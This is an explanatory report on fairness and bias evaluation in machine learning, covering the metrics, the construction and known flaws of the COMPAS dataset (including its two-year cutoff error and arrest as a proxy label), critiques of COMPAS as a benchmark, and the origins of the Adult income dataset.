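# Fairness and bias evaluation on the COMPAS, Adult, law-school and MIMIC datasets

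## The four datasets and how a fairness evaluation uses them

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer models used in decisions about people, such as those on loans, jail or hospital care, treat some groups worse than others, and of how to fix the models that do. Much of its evidence comes from experiments on records of real people, and researchers reuse the same few datasets year after year. This report covers four of them. COMPAS covers criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. Adult covers people who answered a US government survey in March 1994. The law-school dataset follows students who entered American law schools in the fall of 1991, up to the bar exam they must pass to practise. MIMIC contains the hospital records of intensive-care patients in Boston.

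COMPAS is a commercial tool that gives a defendant a risk rating from 1 to 10, called the COMPAS score. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the COMPAS dataset to check the tool for racial bias, by matching scores with jail and court records. One use of the dataset is to audit the score, which means comparing the ratings with what happened to the defendants afterwards. Another is to train a new model on the records without using the score, usually to test a new technique. Bias in the new model is not evidence about the tool that the court used.

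### The steps of an evaluation

A fairness evaluation involves a series of choices, each of which can change the result. The researcher chooses a data file and a column for the model to predict, called the label, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. They also choose the features, which are the columns the model may use to make the prediction, and a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that defines the groups to compare. Then they divide the rows at random, train a classifier (a model that answers yes or no) on one part, and run it on rows it has not seen. Finally, they compare the results between groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the standard practice as computing one number on the test rows and comparing it with a fixed threshold. An audit of the COMPAS score doesn't require choosing features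 or training a classifier, because the ratings already exist.

The same dataset name can refer to files of different sizes. Adult has 48,842 rows, or 45,222 after cleaning, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021). In the corpus of fairness datasets presented in *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), Adult has 32,560 rows, and COMPAS comes in several versions, including one with 6,172 rows and another with 11,757. Choosing a label also takes some thought, because it is often a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for one nobody recorded. The COMPAS files, for example, contain new arrests, which are not the same as new crimes.

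Readers cannot always tell which choices a team made. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 280 uses of datasets in 142 papers and tried to identify the version, label, features and sensitive attribute in each. For 47 uses, they could not make even an educated guess at the sensitive attribute.

The make-up of the test set also affects how fair a model appears. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared bias mitigation methods, which are changes to the data, the training or the predictions intended to reduce a measured disparity. The methods that prompted a large language model looked 36 to 138 percent fairer on a test set with equal numbers from each group and each label than on one with realistic proportions. Earlier studies had used balanced test sets, which largely explains their good results.

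Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did a complete run on all four datasets in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, because their study of explanations required ordinary classifiers. They used half of each dataset to train the classifiers, a tenth for the final test, and the rest for the explanations. They excluded the sensitive attribute from the features. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, converted to a probability) and a small neural network, and they counted any probability above 0.5 as a yes.

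### The measures, on an invented example

Suppose a bank has a model that flags borrowers who will probably default. The bank tests it on 200 past borrowers, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The label is positive for those who defaulted.

| Group | Defaulted, flagged | Defaulted, not flagged | Repaid, flagged | Repaid, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 12 | 48 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 8 | 72 |

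Statisticians call a table of counts like this a confusion matrix. From left to right, its columns hold the true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives.

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is positive, which is 40 percent in A and 20 percent in B. Data have class imbalance when one value of the label is much more common than the other. The imbalance here is mild, since 60 of the 200 defaulted.

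Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right, 78 percent in A and 84 percent in B. The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive label whom the model misses, 10 of the 40 defaulters in A (25 percent) and 8 of the 20 in B (40 percent). The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of people with a positive label whom the model flags, 75 percent in A and 60 percent in B. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label whom the model flags, 12 of the 60 who repaid in A (20 percent) and 8 of the 80 in B (10 percent). Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged people whose label is positive, 30 of 42 in A (71 percent) and 12 of 20 in B (60 percent).

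The model has higher accuracy in group B but higher balanced accuracy in group A, at 77.5 percent compared with 75 percent in B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that the model gets right. The many people in B who repaid are easy to classify correctly, which raises the model's plain accuracy there. A model that flagged nobody would have 80 percent accuracy in group B but a balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

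Fairness measures compare these numbers between groups. The demographic parity difference is the gap in the share predicted positive, here 42 minus 20, or 22 percentage points. It doesn't take into account who actually defaulted, which Le Quy and colleagues consider its main weakness. The equalized odds difference does. It is the larger of the gap in true positive rate (15 points) and the gap in false positive rate (10 points), so here it is 15 points.

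Papers combine the two gaps differently. Le Quy and colleagues add them, which would give 25 points in the bank's case. Li and colleagues average them, which gives 12.5, and call the result the average odds difference. They also report the gap in true positive rate alone, as the equal opportunity difference. Anyone who compares "odds" figures from several papers without checking the formulas may be comparing a sum with an average.

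Some metrics also depend on which label counts as positive. On COMPAS, Balagopalan and colleagues treat re-offending as positive, while Li and colleagues treat "no recidivism" as positive because they want a 1 to stand for the favourable outcome. If we swap the labels in the bank's table in the same way, so that repaying is positive, the demographic parity difference stays at 22 points and the equalized odds difference at 15. But the equal opportunity difference drops from 15 to 10, and precision, which was higher in A, is now higher in B (90 percent against 83).

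Ferrara gives the four-fifths rule from US employment guidance as an example of the fixed threshold at the end of the standard procedure. Under this rule, no group's rate of favourable decisions should fall below 80 percent of the most favoured group's rate. In the bank's case, 58 percent of A are not flagged, compared with 80 percent of B. The ratio is about 0.73, so the model fails the rule. Ferrara objects that a single figure like this hides how much chance affects it when a group is small.

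The measures so far require yes-or-no predictions. Most classifiers first produce a probability, which is then converted to a yes or no using a cut-off, commonly 0.5. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. If three defaulters have predicted risks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two people who repaid have 0.5 and 0.2, the defaulter has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

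If a model is calibrated, about 30 percent of the people with a predicted risk of 30 percent should turn out positive. A fairness evaluation checks that this holds within each group. A model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every predicted risk leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes a calibrated model underestimate risk.

Balagopalan and colleagues describe their classifiers as well calibrated on all four datasets, citing Brier scores between 0.06 and 0.29 across groups. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, so lower is better. A model that gave everybody a probability of one half would score 0.25, which is better than 0.29, so "well calibrated" seems too strong for the group with that score.

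### The four datasets side by side

The row counts and labels below come from Balagopalan and colleagues. They report the majority label's share of their test rows, which gives the share of positive labels.

| Dataset | Source | Years | Rows | Label | Share positive | Usual sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | ProPublica, from Broward County records | Defendants scored 2013–2014 | 6,150 | Defendant re-offends | 45% | Race, sex, age |
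| Adult | US Current Population Survey | March 1994 | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | 22% | Sex, race, age |
| Law school | Law School Admission Council study | Students entering in fall 1991 | 20,427 | Student passes the bar | 95% | Race, sex |
| MIMIC | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | More than a decade of stays, released 2016 | 21,139 | Patient dies in intensive care | 12% | Sex, ethnicity, age |

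These shares can differ between versions of a dataset. The class ratios in Le Quy and colleagues give 45 percent again for COMPAS and 25 percent for Adult, but 89 percent rather than 95 for a version of the law-school data with 20,798 rows. In that version, 11 percent of students fail instead of 5, so the rarer outcome is about twice as common.

The meaning of an error also changes between datasets. A false positive on COMPAS is a person the model wrongly expects to reoffend, while on the law-school data it is a student the model wrongly expects to pass, an error that usually favors the student.

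The same procedure gives very different results on the four datasets. With logistic regression, Balagopalan and colleagues found a demographic parity difference between the sexes of 17.5 points on Adult and 1.4 points on MIMIC. The difference was 22.1 points between two race groups on COMPAS and 25.9 points across five race groups on the law-school data. These figures can't be used to rank the datasets by fairness, because two compare sexes and two compare race groups. They also depend on the model. When the team replaced logistic regression with a neural network, the law-school figure fell to 13.7 points.

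Predictive performance also varied by dataset, with logistic regression reaching an AUROC of about 0.90 on Adult, 0.89 on the law-school data, 0.81 on MIMIC and 0.73 on COMPAS. On the law-school data, logistic regression was 78.5 percent accurate and the neural network 88.8 percent, both below the 95 percent achieved by predicting that every student passes. The team accepted this when they chose to train on equal numbers of passes and failures, because the models otherwise hardly ever predicted a failure.

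### Why researchers keep using the same tables

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness datasets*, surveyed 558 fairness papers from 2014 to mid-2021. They documented 226 datasets, more than 100 of which appeared in only one paper each. Adult was used in 118 papers and COMPAS in 81. German Credit, a file of 1,000 bank customers from the 1970s, came third with 35, and the law-school data came sixth with 17. MIMIC was not among the nine datasets with ten or more uses, and the survey's entry for MIMIC-III, the 2016 release of the hospital records, lists only four fairness papers. So when people speak of results "on the standard fairness datasets", they mostly mean Adult and COMPAS.

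The same survey questioned whether its three most popular datasets were suitable as general benchmarks. That criticism does not seem to have changed practice much. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) covers 95 software engineering studies, of which 48 used Adult, 37 German Credit and 30 COMPAS. The least-used dataset in its table has five uses, and the table includes neither the law-school data nor MIMIC.

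Papers from 2026 use much the same datasets. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests its theory on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and a file about a Portuguese bank's marketing calls. *FairRF* (2026) uses those four and a survey of medical spending. Li and colleagues use Adult, COMPAS and a file of credit-card customers, and Ferrara's thesis also has experiments on Adult and COMPAS. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) uses German Credit partly because a survey by Fabris and colleagues, which warned against the dataset, had found it to be the third most used. The paper also gives better reasons, including that the dataset comes with a single real-world task and a manageable number of features.

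Convenience explains much of this. The files are plain tables, small enough for any laptop, and they already include the sensitive attributes. Other suitable datasets were hard to find and download for a long time, according to *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification* (2023), which provides code for downloading 20 of them. IBM's free software package AI Fairness 360 includes ready-made versions of the popular datasets, and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* used those versions to make its work reproducible.

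Researchers also use these datasets because earlier papers did. A team with a new bias mitigation method has to show that it beats the old ones, and the simplest way is to run it on the data that the old ones used. Fabris and colleagues trace the habit to a few influential early publications, including ProPublica's article, which gave later researchers an incentive to use the same data. They also see some merit in the datasets, because the records come from real human processes, the base rates differ between groups, and a familiar dataset reassures readers that nobody invented the data to suit the algorithm.

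Those are fair reasons for using the datasets to compare methods, but weaker reasons for trusting the files. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) states that its benchmarks, including Adult and COMPAS, need no additional cleaning for fairness research. Three years earlier, Fabris and colleagues wrote that COMPAS needs more cleaning than ProPublica did, because it has redundant columns and time-dependent flaws in the label. Familiarity with the datasets probably makes it easier for researchers to skip that cleaning.

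Anyone can download the COMPAS, Adult and law-school datasets, although the entry for COMPAS in *Bias Begins with Data* has a question mark where the licence should be. To get MIMIC, a researcher must first complete training in research on human subjects and sign a data use agreement. This restriction is enough to exclude it from some surveys, such as the one by Le Quy and colleagues, which considered only datasets that are publicly available from a known repository. MIMIC is also a large body of raw hospital records, with no ready-made column to predict.

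## How jail and court records became the COMPAS dataset

To audit the COMPAS score, ProPublica needed each defendant's ratings and a record of what the defendant did afterwards. The county sheriff had the ratings, and the court clerk, the jail and the state prison system had the other records. ProPublica had to make many decisions to join these records, and nearly all of those decisions are built into the files researchers download today.

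### From scores to a two-year label

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (May 2016) describes how its reporters built the dataset. They chose Broward County because it was large, used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and was in a state with strong open-records laws. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. Since the county mainly used the score for pretrial decisions, they discarded assessments from probation, parole and other stages, which left 11,757 people.

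Each person had at least three scores, for the risk of recidivism (reoffending), of violence and of failing to appear in court. ProPublica analysed the first two. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as predictions that the person would reoffend, because a guide from the vendor, Northpointe (now called equivant), says that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

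The reporters then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county court clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Clerks sometimes mistype names and dates, so some defendants got the wrong history. In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found errors in 3.75 percent, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. If that rate holds for all 11,757 people, about 440 have a wrong match, though the number could be from 230 to 650.

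ProPublica couldn't always tell which charge had led to an assessment, so it linked each score to a case with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the assessment. It removed people from its analysis when it could find no such case.

In the last step, ProPublica labelled a person a recidivist if they were arrested again within two years and booked into jail for an offence that took place after the one that prompted the score. Traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count. The two-year window follows the vendor's guide, which describes the score as a prediction of "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years". An arrest for petty theft therefore counts the same as one for robbery. For people with no new arrest, ProPublica subtracted any time in jail or prison from the two years.

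*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) lists further flaws in the resulting files. ProPublica calculated each person's age as of April 2016, when it collected the records, so everyone is listed as one to three years older than they were when the county scored them. This is a problem because many researchers use age both as a feature and as a sensitive attribute. For 688 people with more than one assessment date, ProPublica kept one date by a rule that Barenstein did not trace. It is also unclear whether a defendant who left Florida and committed a crime elsewhere would appear in the data.

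### Why papers report different row counts

Most of the numbers in the literature correspond to some stage of this process.

| People | Who they are |
|---|---|
| 18,610 | Everyone the county scored in 2013 and 2014 |
| 11,757 | Those it scored before trial |
| 11,001 | The same people without the last 756 ID numbers |
| 10,331 | The same again, without 670 people for whom ProPublica found no case |
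| 7,214 | The two-year file: people with two years of follow-up, or with a new arrest within two years |
| 6,172 | People in the two-year file whose charge ProPublica could link to the score |
| 6,150 | Black and white defendants in the two-year file |
| 5,278 | Black and white defendants among the 6,172 |

Nobody seems to know why ProPublica dropped the last 756 people. Barenstein found that many of them had two full years of follow-up. ProPublica calculated error rates for the 7,214 people, which required only a score and an outcome. It used the 6,172 for a regression that also accounted for the current charge.

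About one person in seven differs between the groups of 6,172 and 6,150 defendants, despite their similar sizes. The larger group includes 894 Hispanic, Asian, Native American and other defendants who are missing from the smaller one, which instead has 872 Black and white defendants without a linked charge. The 6,150 rows that Balagopalan and colleagues used match the smaller group exactly.

Papers from the last two years use still more versions of the dataset. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) starts from 11,001 people. *VAR* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing models with similar performance, reports 6,907 defendants, a number that none of ProPublica's steps produces. Both papers say the dataset was designed to predict reoffending, but ProPublica designed it to check COMPAS's predictions.

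*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) has the largest count, with 60,789 observations, over three times the number of people the county scored. Only a third of the rows hold the recidivism score, evidently because the raw file has a separate row for each of a person's three scores. About 31 percent of the rows come from the probation agency, whose assessments ProPublica had excluded.

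### The cutoff error

The most serious known mistake is that the two-year file, and so the smaller files researchers cut from it, includes defendants without two years of follow-up. ProPublica's criminal records end on 1 April 2016, so a defendant needed to be screened with COMPAS by 1 April 2014 to have two years of follow-up. Barenstein plotted the screening dates and found people in the file who were screened as late as the end of December 2014.

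ProPublica kept anyone with two years of follow-up, and also anyone with a new arrest within two years. For someone the county screened in October 2014, the records cover only the next 18 months. That person stays in the file as a recidivist if police arrested them again in that time, and drops out otherwise. As a result, all 998 people in the file who were screened after the cutoff for two years of follow-up are recidivists.

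Without these people, 2,253 of 6,216 defendants have a new arrest within two years, a base rate of 36.2 percent. With them, it is 3,251 of 7,214, or 45.1 percent. Barenstein separately estimated the two-year rate from all 10,331 people, using a method that allows for different lengths of follow-up, and got 34 percent, which supports the lower figure.

The counts below, from Barenstein's tables, show which fairness measures the error affects.

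| | Score low | Score medium or high |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 2,681 | 1,282 |
| New arrest, screening by 1 April 2014 | 841 | 1,412 |
| New arrest, screening after 1 April 2014 | 375 | 623 |

The false positive rate uses only the top row, so it is 1,282 out of 3,963, or 32.3 percent, with or without the extra people. Positive predictive value uses the right-hand column, which includes them. Removing them lowers it from 61 to 52 percent and raises the share of low-scoring people who had no new arrest from 69 to 76 percent.

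The false negative rate depends on the two lower rows, so the correction could have changed it. It fell only from 37.4 to 37.3 percent because the late arrivals had scored much like the other recidivists. Of the late arrivals, 62 percent had a medium or high score, compared with 63 percent of the rest. The two groups might not be so similar under another score or a newly trained model.

The same pattern holds within each race. Among Black defendants, the base rate falls from 51 to 43 percent and positive predictive value falls by 8 points. Among white defendants, the base rate falls from 39 to 30 percent and positive predictive value falls by 10 points. Black defendants still have a higher false positive rate, which was ProPublica's best-known finding.

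Barenstein thinks the mistake may matter little in practice, since Northpointe is unlikely to have made it when developing the score. It matters more for models trained on the two-year file. They learn a base rate about nine percentage points too high, so their predicted risks will tend to be too high as well. If their features include the screening date, they can also learn that everyone in the file screened after the cutoff reoffended. The mistake affects ranking measures less. The curves used to calculate the COMPAS score's AUROC are nearly identical in the two versions of the file.

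No one described the error in print for three years. Northpointe used the same files in its reply to ProPublica and missed it. One way to avoid the problem is to model how long people go without a new arrest, which uses short follow-ups instead of discarding them. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) takes this approach with about 10,000 of the defendants to test whether racial disparities in the time to a new arrest have causes beyond the risk score.

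### Arrest as a proxy label

Even with the cutoff corrected, the dataset still uses arrest as a proxy for crime. Some people commit crimes without being caught, and others are arrested for things they didn't do. If these errors are more common in one group than another, a model that predicts arrest fairly can still be unfair when used to predict offending.

For minor offences, there is good reason to suspect that the chance of an offender being arrested differs by race. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs. Yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Police have less discretion over violent crime, so some researchers have treated arrests for violence as a nearly unbiased measure of offending.

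*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) compared arrest rates by offender race in about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Police made an arrest in 56 percent of the incidents with a white offender and 42 percent of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for robbery (36 percent for white offenders and 19 percent for Black offenders) and aggravated assault (62 and 44 percent). It was smaller for murder (73 and 67 percent) and rape (27 and 25 percent).

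For violent crime, then, the bias runs in the opposite direction from the one people expect for drug crime. Much of this bias comes from differences between places. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54 percent, and 57 percent of offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but half of Tennessee incidents with a Black offender were in Memphis. The paper suggests that police may put less effort into poor and segregated areas, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

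The 16 states do not include Florida, and the data omit unreported crimes. When the team used regression to isolate the effect of race, the size and even the direction of the effect depended on which crimes they included. Still, a label that captures about a quarter of rapes and 70 percent of murders is a rough measure of violent offending, whatever the offender's race.

Fogliato and colleagues (2020) used a hypothetical case to work out how much these problems could change an audit of the COMPAS score. If white defendants in Broward actually reoffended as often as Black defendants, and the recorded rates differed only because some white recidivists escaped arrest, about 12 percent of the white defendants would have the wrong label. That is 294 of the 2,454 white defendants in ProPublica's two-year file.

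In that file, 1,488 white defendants have no new arrest, and 349 of them had a medium or high score. If all 294 hidden recidivists had low scores, the actual false positive rate for white defendants would be 349 out of the remaining 1,194, or 29 percent, and the actual false negative rate would be 60 percent. If all 294 had medium or high scores, the rates would be 5 and 37 percent. The corresponding rates for Black defendants are 45 and 28 percent, so both gaps remain in either case. For most of the possibilities in between, the paper finds larger disparities than those in the arrest data.

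To keep the presentation simple, the paper's calculation assumes that police catch every Black recidivist. The later results on robbery and assault suggest that hidden recidivists could just as well be Black. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the label matters than evidence about which way it misleads in Broward. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) recreates the analysis and warns that such studies can give a false sense of security if their assumptions are unrealistic.

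### Simple models against the COMPAS score

Researchers have also used the dataset to test whether COMPAS, a commercial tool, predicts recidivism better than much simpler methods. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid reported that a linear classifier using only age and number of previous convictions was as accurate as the COMPAS score. People with little or no expertise in criminal justice did about as well after reading short descriptions of the defendants.

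Matching the COMPAS score does not require very accurate predictions. By Barenstein's count, the score is right for 65.4 percent of people in the two-year file. Predicting "no new arrest" for everyone would be right for 54.9 percent, so the score seems to add about ten points. In the corrected file, the score is right for 65.8 percent and the blanket prediction for 63.8 percent, a difference of only two points. Accuracy at a single cut-off understates how well a ten-point scale predicts, but ProPublica's test of how well the full scale ranks people gave 66.4 percent, where guessing would give 50. Northpointe's own study describes values between 60 and 70 as low to moderate.

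In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that Dressel and Farid's paper, published in that journal, was wrong to describe COMPAS as using 137 inputs, because most of those items measure a defendant's needs and play no part in predicting risk. The company also objected that the paper had no external validation sample.

The first point corrects the description of the tool but doesn't affect the accuracy comparison. If anything, we would expect a two-feature model to match a tool with few inputs. The second objection is stronger. A model trained and tested on Broward records has an advantage because it can learn local arrest patterns and ProPublica's cutoff error. Its accuracy on those records may not carry over to another county.

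Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to infer parts of the COMPAS formula from the public data. They concluded that some of ProPublica's claims about what the formula contains were wrong, and that a model based on age alone is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. Unequal error rates are therefore hard to treat as proof that race entered the formula. The inequality can still be harmful, because a court that used the age-only model would make the same kinds of mistakes.

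They also found defendants with long criminal histories and low scores, and suspected that the county often miscalculates scores from faulty inputs. The dataset can't be used to confirm or rule this out, because it lacks the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, which has over 130 questions. ProPublica also matched records by name, which could have attached the wrong history to some of these people.

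Northpointe answered that COMPAS is a suite of scores for different purposes, each with a basis in criminological theory. Rudin and co-authors replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that theory needs support from data. They argued that a secret model with no clear performance advantage should not be used for such serious decisions, where a typing error in the inputs could affect someone's liberty.

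### The case against COMPAS as a benchmark

In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should stop using the dataset as a generic test for fairness methods. The group includes computer scientists, psychologists and a member of the American Civil Liberties Union.

Part of their argument is that the label, a new arrest of any kind, is a poor stand-in for flight or violent crime, which are among the few reasons American courts accept as legitimate for holding somebody before trial. They cite the evidence on arrest and offending, and add that police practices differ from place to place in ways that correlate with race. The features have the same problem, because a count of previous arrests partly measures how heavily police patrolled a person's neighbourhood. The paper quotes a former public defender from New Orleans, who said she could learn little from three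 past arrests if the man was Black, but a good deal if he was white.

Detention also limits the data, because researchers can observe whether defendants are arrested again in the community only if a judge released them. Judges detain some groups more often than others, and they probably detain people with high scores more often, so the released defendants are an unrepresentative sample. Correcting for this would require knowing everything the judge knew. Barenstein cites work by the economist Bo Cowgill, who found that COMPAS scores influence bail decisions in Broward and that longer detention affects later recidivism, which means the score can affect the label.

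The two-year window is also a poor match for a pretrial score, which is supposed to cover the time until the case ends. *It's COMPASlicated* notes in its appendix that ProPublica kept following some people after their cases had closed. The appendix also objects to turning scores into yes-or-no predictions at an arbitrary threshold. Even among people with the highest scores on a different pretrial tool in Kentucky, only 26 percent had a new arrest.

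Fairer predictions of arrest do not necessarily make court decisions fairer, because judges can ignore a score and counties decide for themselves which scores should lead to which recommendations. To study decisions, researchers need other records, such as the more than ten thousand court records that *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* collected from before and after Broward adopted COMPAS.

Bao and colleagues blame the conference system for much of the dataset's popularity. Authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment that a reviewer has requested, so they use a ready-made dataset. Leaving COMPAS out can also get a paper rejected. This haste leads to strange results, including papers that treat a "high risk" prediction as the outcome a defendant would prefer because the file codes it as positive. Bao and colleagues recommend testing methods on well-designed simulations and working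 with criminal justice researchers when making claims about courts.

Few researchers dispute the criticisms directly. Those who defend using COMPAS usually argue that a narrow use is still acceptable. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the concerns but uses COMPAS because its method improves on an earlier one that was presented on the same data. It offers the results only as a technical comparison and warns that no reliable ground truth exists. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) notes the heavy criticism of the dataset but still reports experiments on it. Fabris and colleagues have doubts about COMPAS as a benchmark but credit it with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness.

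The narrow defence is reasonable. Two methods can be compared on a flawed table if both use the same version of it and nobody treats the winner as fairer to defendants. Versions with many different row counts are in circulation, so whether both methods used the same one needs checking.

Bao and colleagues exempt substantive research on the COMPAS tool itself from their main criticism. For example, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses the dataset to test whether the COMPAS score predicts a new arrest better than it identifies defendants under 25.

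## How a 1994 income survey became the Adult dataset

Barry Becker and Ron Kohavi, who worked on data mining at the computer company Silicon Graphics, extracted the Adult dataset from a government survey and published it in 1996. Kohavi used it to compare classifiers; it was not built to look for racial bias, as ProPublica's COMPAS dataset was. The first known fairness paper to use Adult appeared thirteen years after the dataset was published.

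### From the survey to the file

The US Census Bureau runs the Current Population Survey every month, with about 60,000 households, to produce the official employment and unemployment figures. Once a year it adds questions, including some about income. Becker took the 1994 answers and kept people over 16 who had an income above $100, worked at least some hours a week and had a survey weight above 1. *Adult* (1996), the file's official page on the UCI Machine Learning Repository, lists these conditions. They left 48,842 people, and the working-hours condition excluded most pensioners.

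A program then split the rows at random into a training file of 32,561 people and a test file of 16,281. The training file has no line of column names, so software that expects one will read the first person's row as the headings. *Bias Begins with Data* gives 32,560 rows for Adult, probably because its count covers only the training file and leaves out that first row.

In *Scaling Up the Accuracy of Naive-Bayes Classifiers*, Kohavi (1996) studied how naive Bayes and decision trees improve with more data. Naive Bayes treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence, while a decision tree sorts records by a series of questions. He tested both, along with NBTree, his hybrid of the two, on 29 datasets, including Adult, German Credit and a mushroom dataset. Adult was useful to him because it was large. His footnote describing the task mentions education and working hours but not race or sex.

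The notes distributed with the file, copied in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, describe it as a "Hard domain with a nice number of records". They also list error rates for 16 methods; a seventeenth crashed. NBTree had the second-lowest rate, 14.1 percent, just behind a variant of naive Bayes. The decision-tree program C4.5 had an error rate of 15.5 percent, and ordinary naive Bayes had 16.1 percent. Predicting a low income for everyone would have given an error rate of 24.8 percent.

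Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the first fairness paper on Adult to 2009. That paper used the dataset partly because it had columns for sensitive attributes. A much-cited 2013 paper used Adult to present Learning Fair Representations (LFR), a method that re-encodes the data to even out predictions between groups while keeping as much other information as possible. By 2021, more than 300 fairness papers had used Adult.

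### What the columns contain

Adult has 14 features. Most are typical of an income survey, such as age, occupation, weekly hours and capital gains. Education appears twice, once in words and once as a number.

The "fnlwgt" column, short for "final weight", is unlike the others. Surveys never reach a perfect cross-section of the population, so the Census Bureau gives each respondent a weight in proportion to the number of people they represent. It adjusts the weights until the totals match separate population estimates for each state, for Hispanic origin by age and sex, and for race by age and sex. Analysts need these weights to turn survey counts into national estimates.

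Researchers often give the weight to the model as a feature instead. The University of Toronto's standard task, for example, uses the first 13 columns, including the weight, and leaves out only native country. This makes little sense, because the weight isn't a fact about the person, and no bank or employer would have it. It also contains some information about race, sex and age, so a model can still pick up on them after a researcher removes those columns. According to the data-sharing site OpenML, the weight has 21,648 different values among the 32,561 people in the training file, so a flexible model could use it to recognise individual rows. The software library TorchUncertainty drops the column because it is not a predictive feature.

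Three columns have missing values: type of employer, occupation and native country. About 7 percent of people lack at least one of them. Kohavi deleted their rows to produce the 45,222-row version, because C4.5 handles unknown values in a complex way that would have made his comparison harder to interpret. The deletion raised the share of people with incomes above $50,000 from 23.93 percent to 24.78 percent, which implies that only about 13 percent of the 3,620 deleted people had incomes that high.

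Deleting the sex column does not remove all information about sex either, because two of the six values in the relationship column are "Husband" and "Wife". Marital status is a weaker clue. The file includes only people with working hours, so if fewer wives than husbands had paid work in 1994, a married person in the file is more likely to be a man. These columns may help explain the 17.5-point gap between the sexes that Balagopalan and colleagues found without using the sex column, although differences in hours and occupation would have caused some gap anyway.

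### The $50,000 label

The notes on the file give no reason for setting the label's threshold at $50,000. That was a high income when the US median was $26,000. Ding and colleagues place it at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

This distorts comparisons of accuracy between groups. Models usually do worse on disadvantaged groups, but Ding and colleagues report that a logistic regression trained on Adult is right for 85 percent of people overall, 91.4 percent of Black people and 92.7 percent of women. A model that predicted a low income for every woman would already be right about 89 percent of the time. On a reconstruction of Adult, a stronger model correctly identified 58.0 percent of white high earners but only 46.5 percent of Black high earners.

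### Moving the threshold

Ding and colleagues made that reconstruction because they wanted to try other thresholds, and Adult does not include anyone's actual income. Finding the original records was difficult because the notes give the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean several products, and the survey they settled on has more than 400 candidate variables. For each column in Adult, they searched for similar variables and translated the codes. They accepted a variable only if every row in Adult still had an exact match in the survey on that column and all previously matched columns.

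"Retiring Adult" exactly matched 13 of Adult's 15 columns, counting the label, to columns in the original survey data. Native country matched only after people from Russia and Guyana were recoded as unknown, and the paper found no exact match for the survey weight. The reconstructed dataset has 49,531 people, 689 more than Adult, probably because the reconstruction couldn't use the condition on the weight that Becker used to select people for Adult.

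They then moved the threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each threshold they trained gradient-boosted trees, a model that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They used 32,094 people for training and 13,755 for testing. Together, these groups have about 7 percent fewer people than the full file, so they presumably dropped people with missing values. They measured accuracy, the demographic parity difference between men and women, and the gap in true positive rate.

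They also ran three bias mitigation methods at every threshold, each set to remove the demographic parity difference. LFR changes the data before training. A second method, by Agarwal and colleagues, changes the training, and the third leaves the trained model unchanged and uses different cut-offs for men and women.

Accuracy and both gaps changed substantially with the income threshold, even without mitigation. With mitigation, removing the disparity reduced accuracy much more at a threshold near $25,000, around the median income, than at one near $50,000. Results on Adult therefore understate how much mitigation would reduce accuracy at a more typical income threshold.

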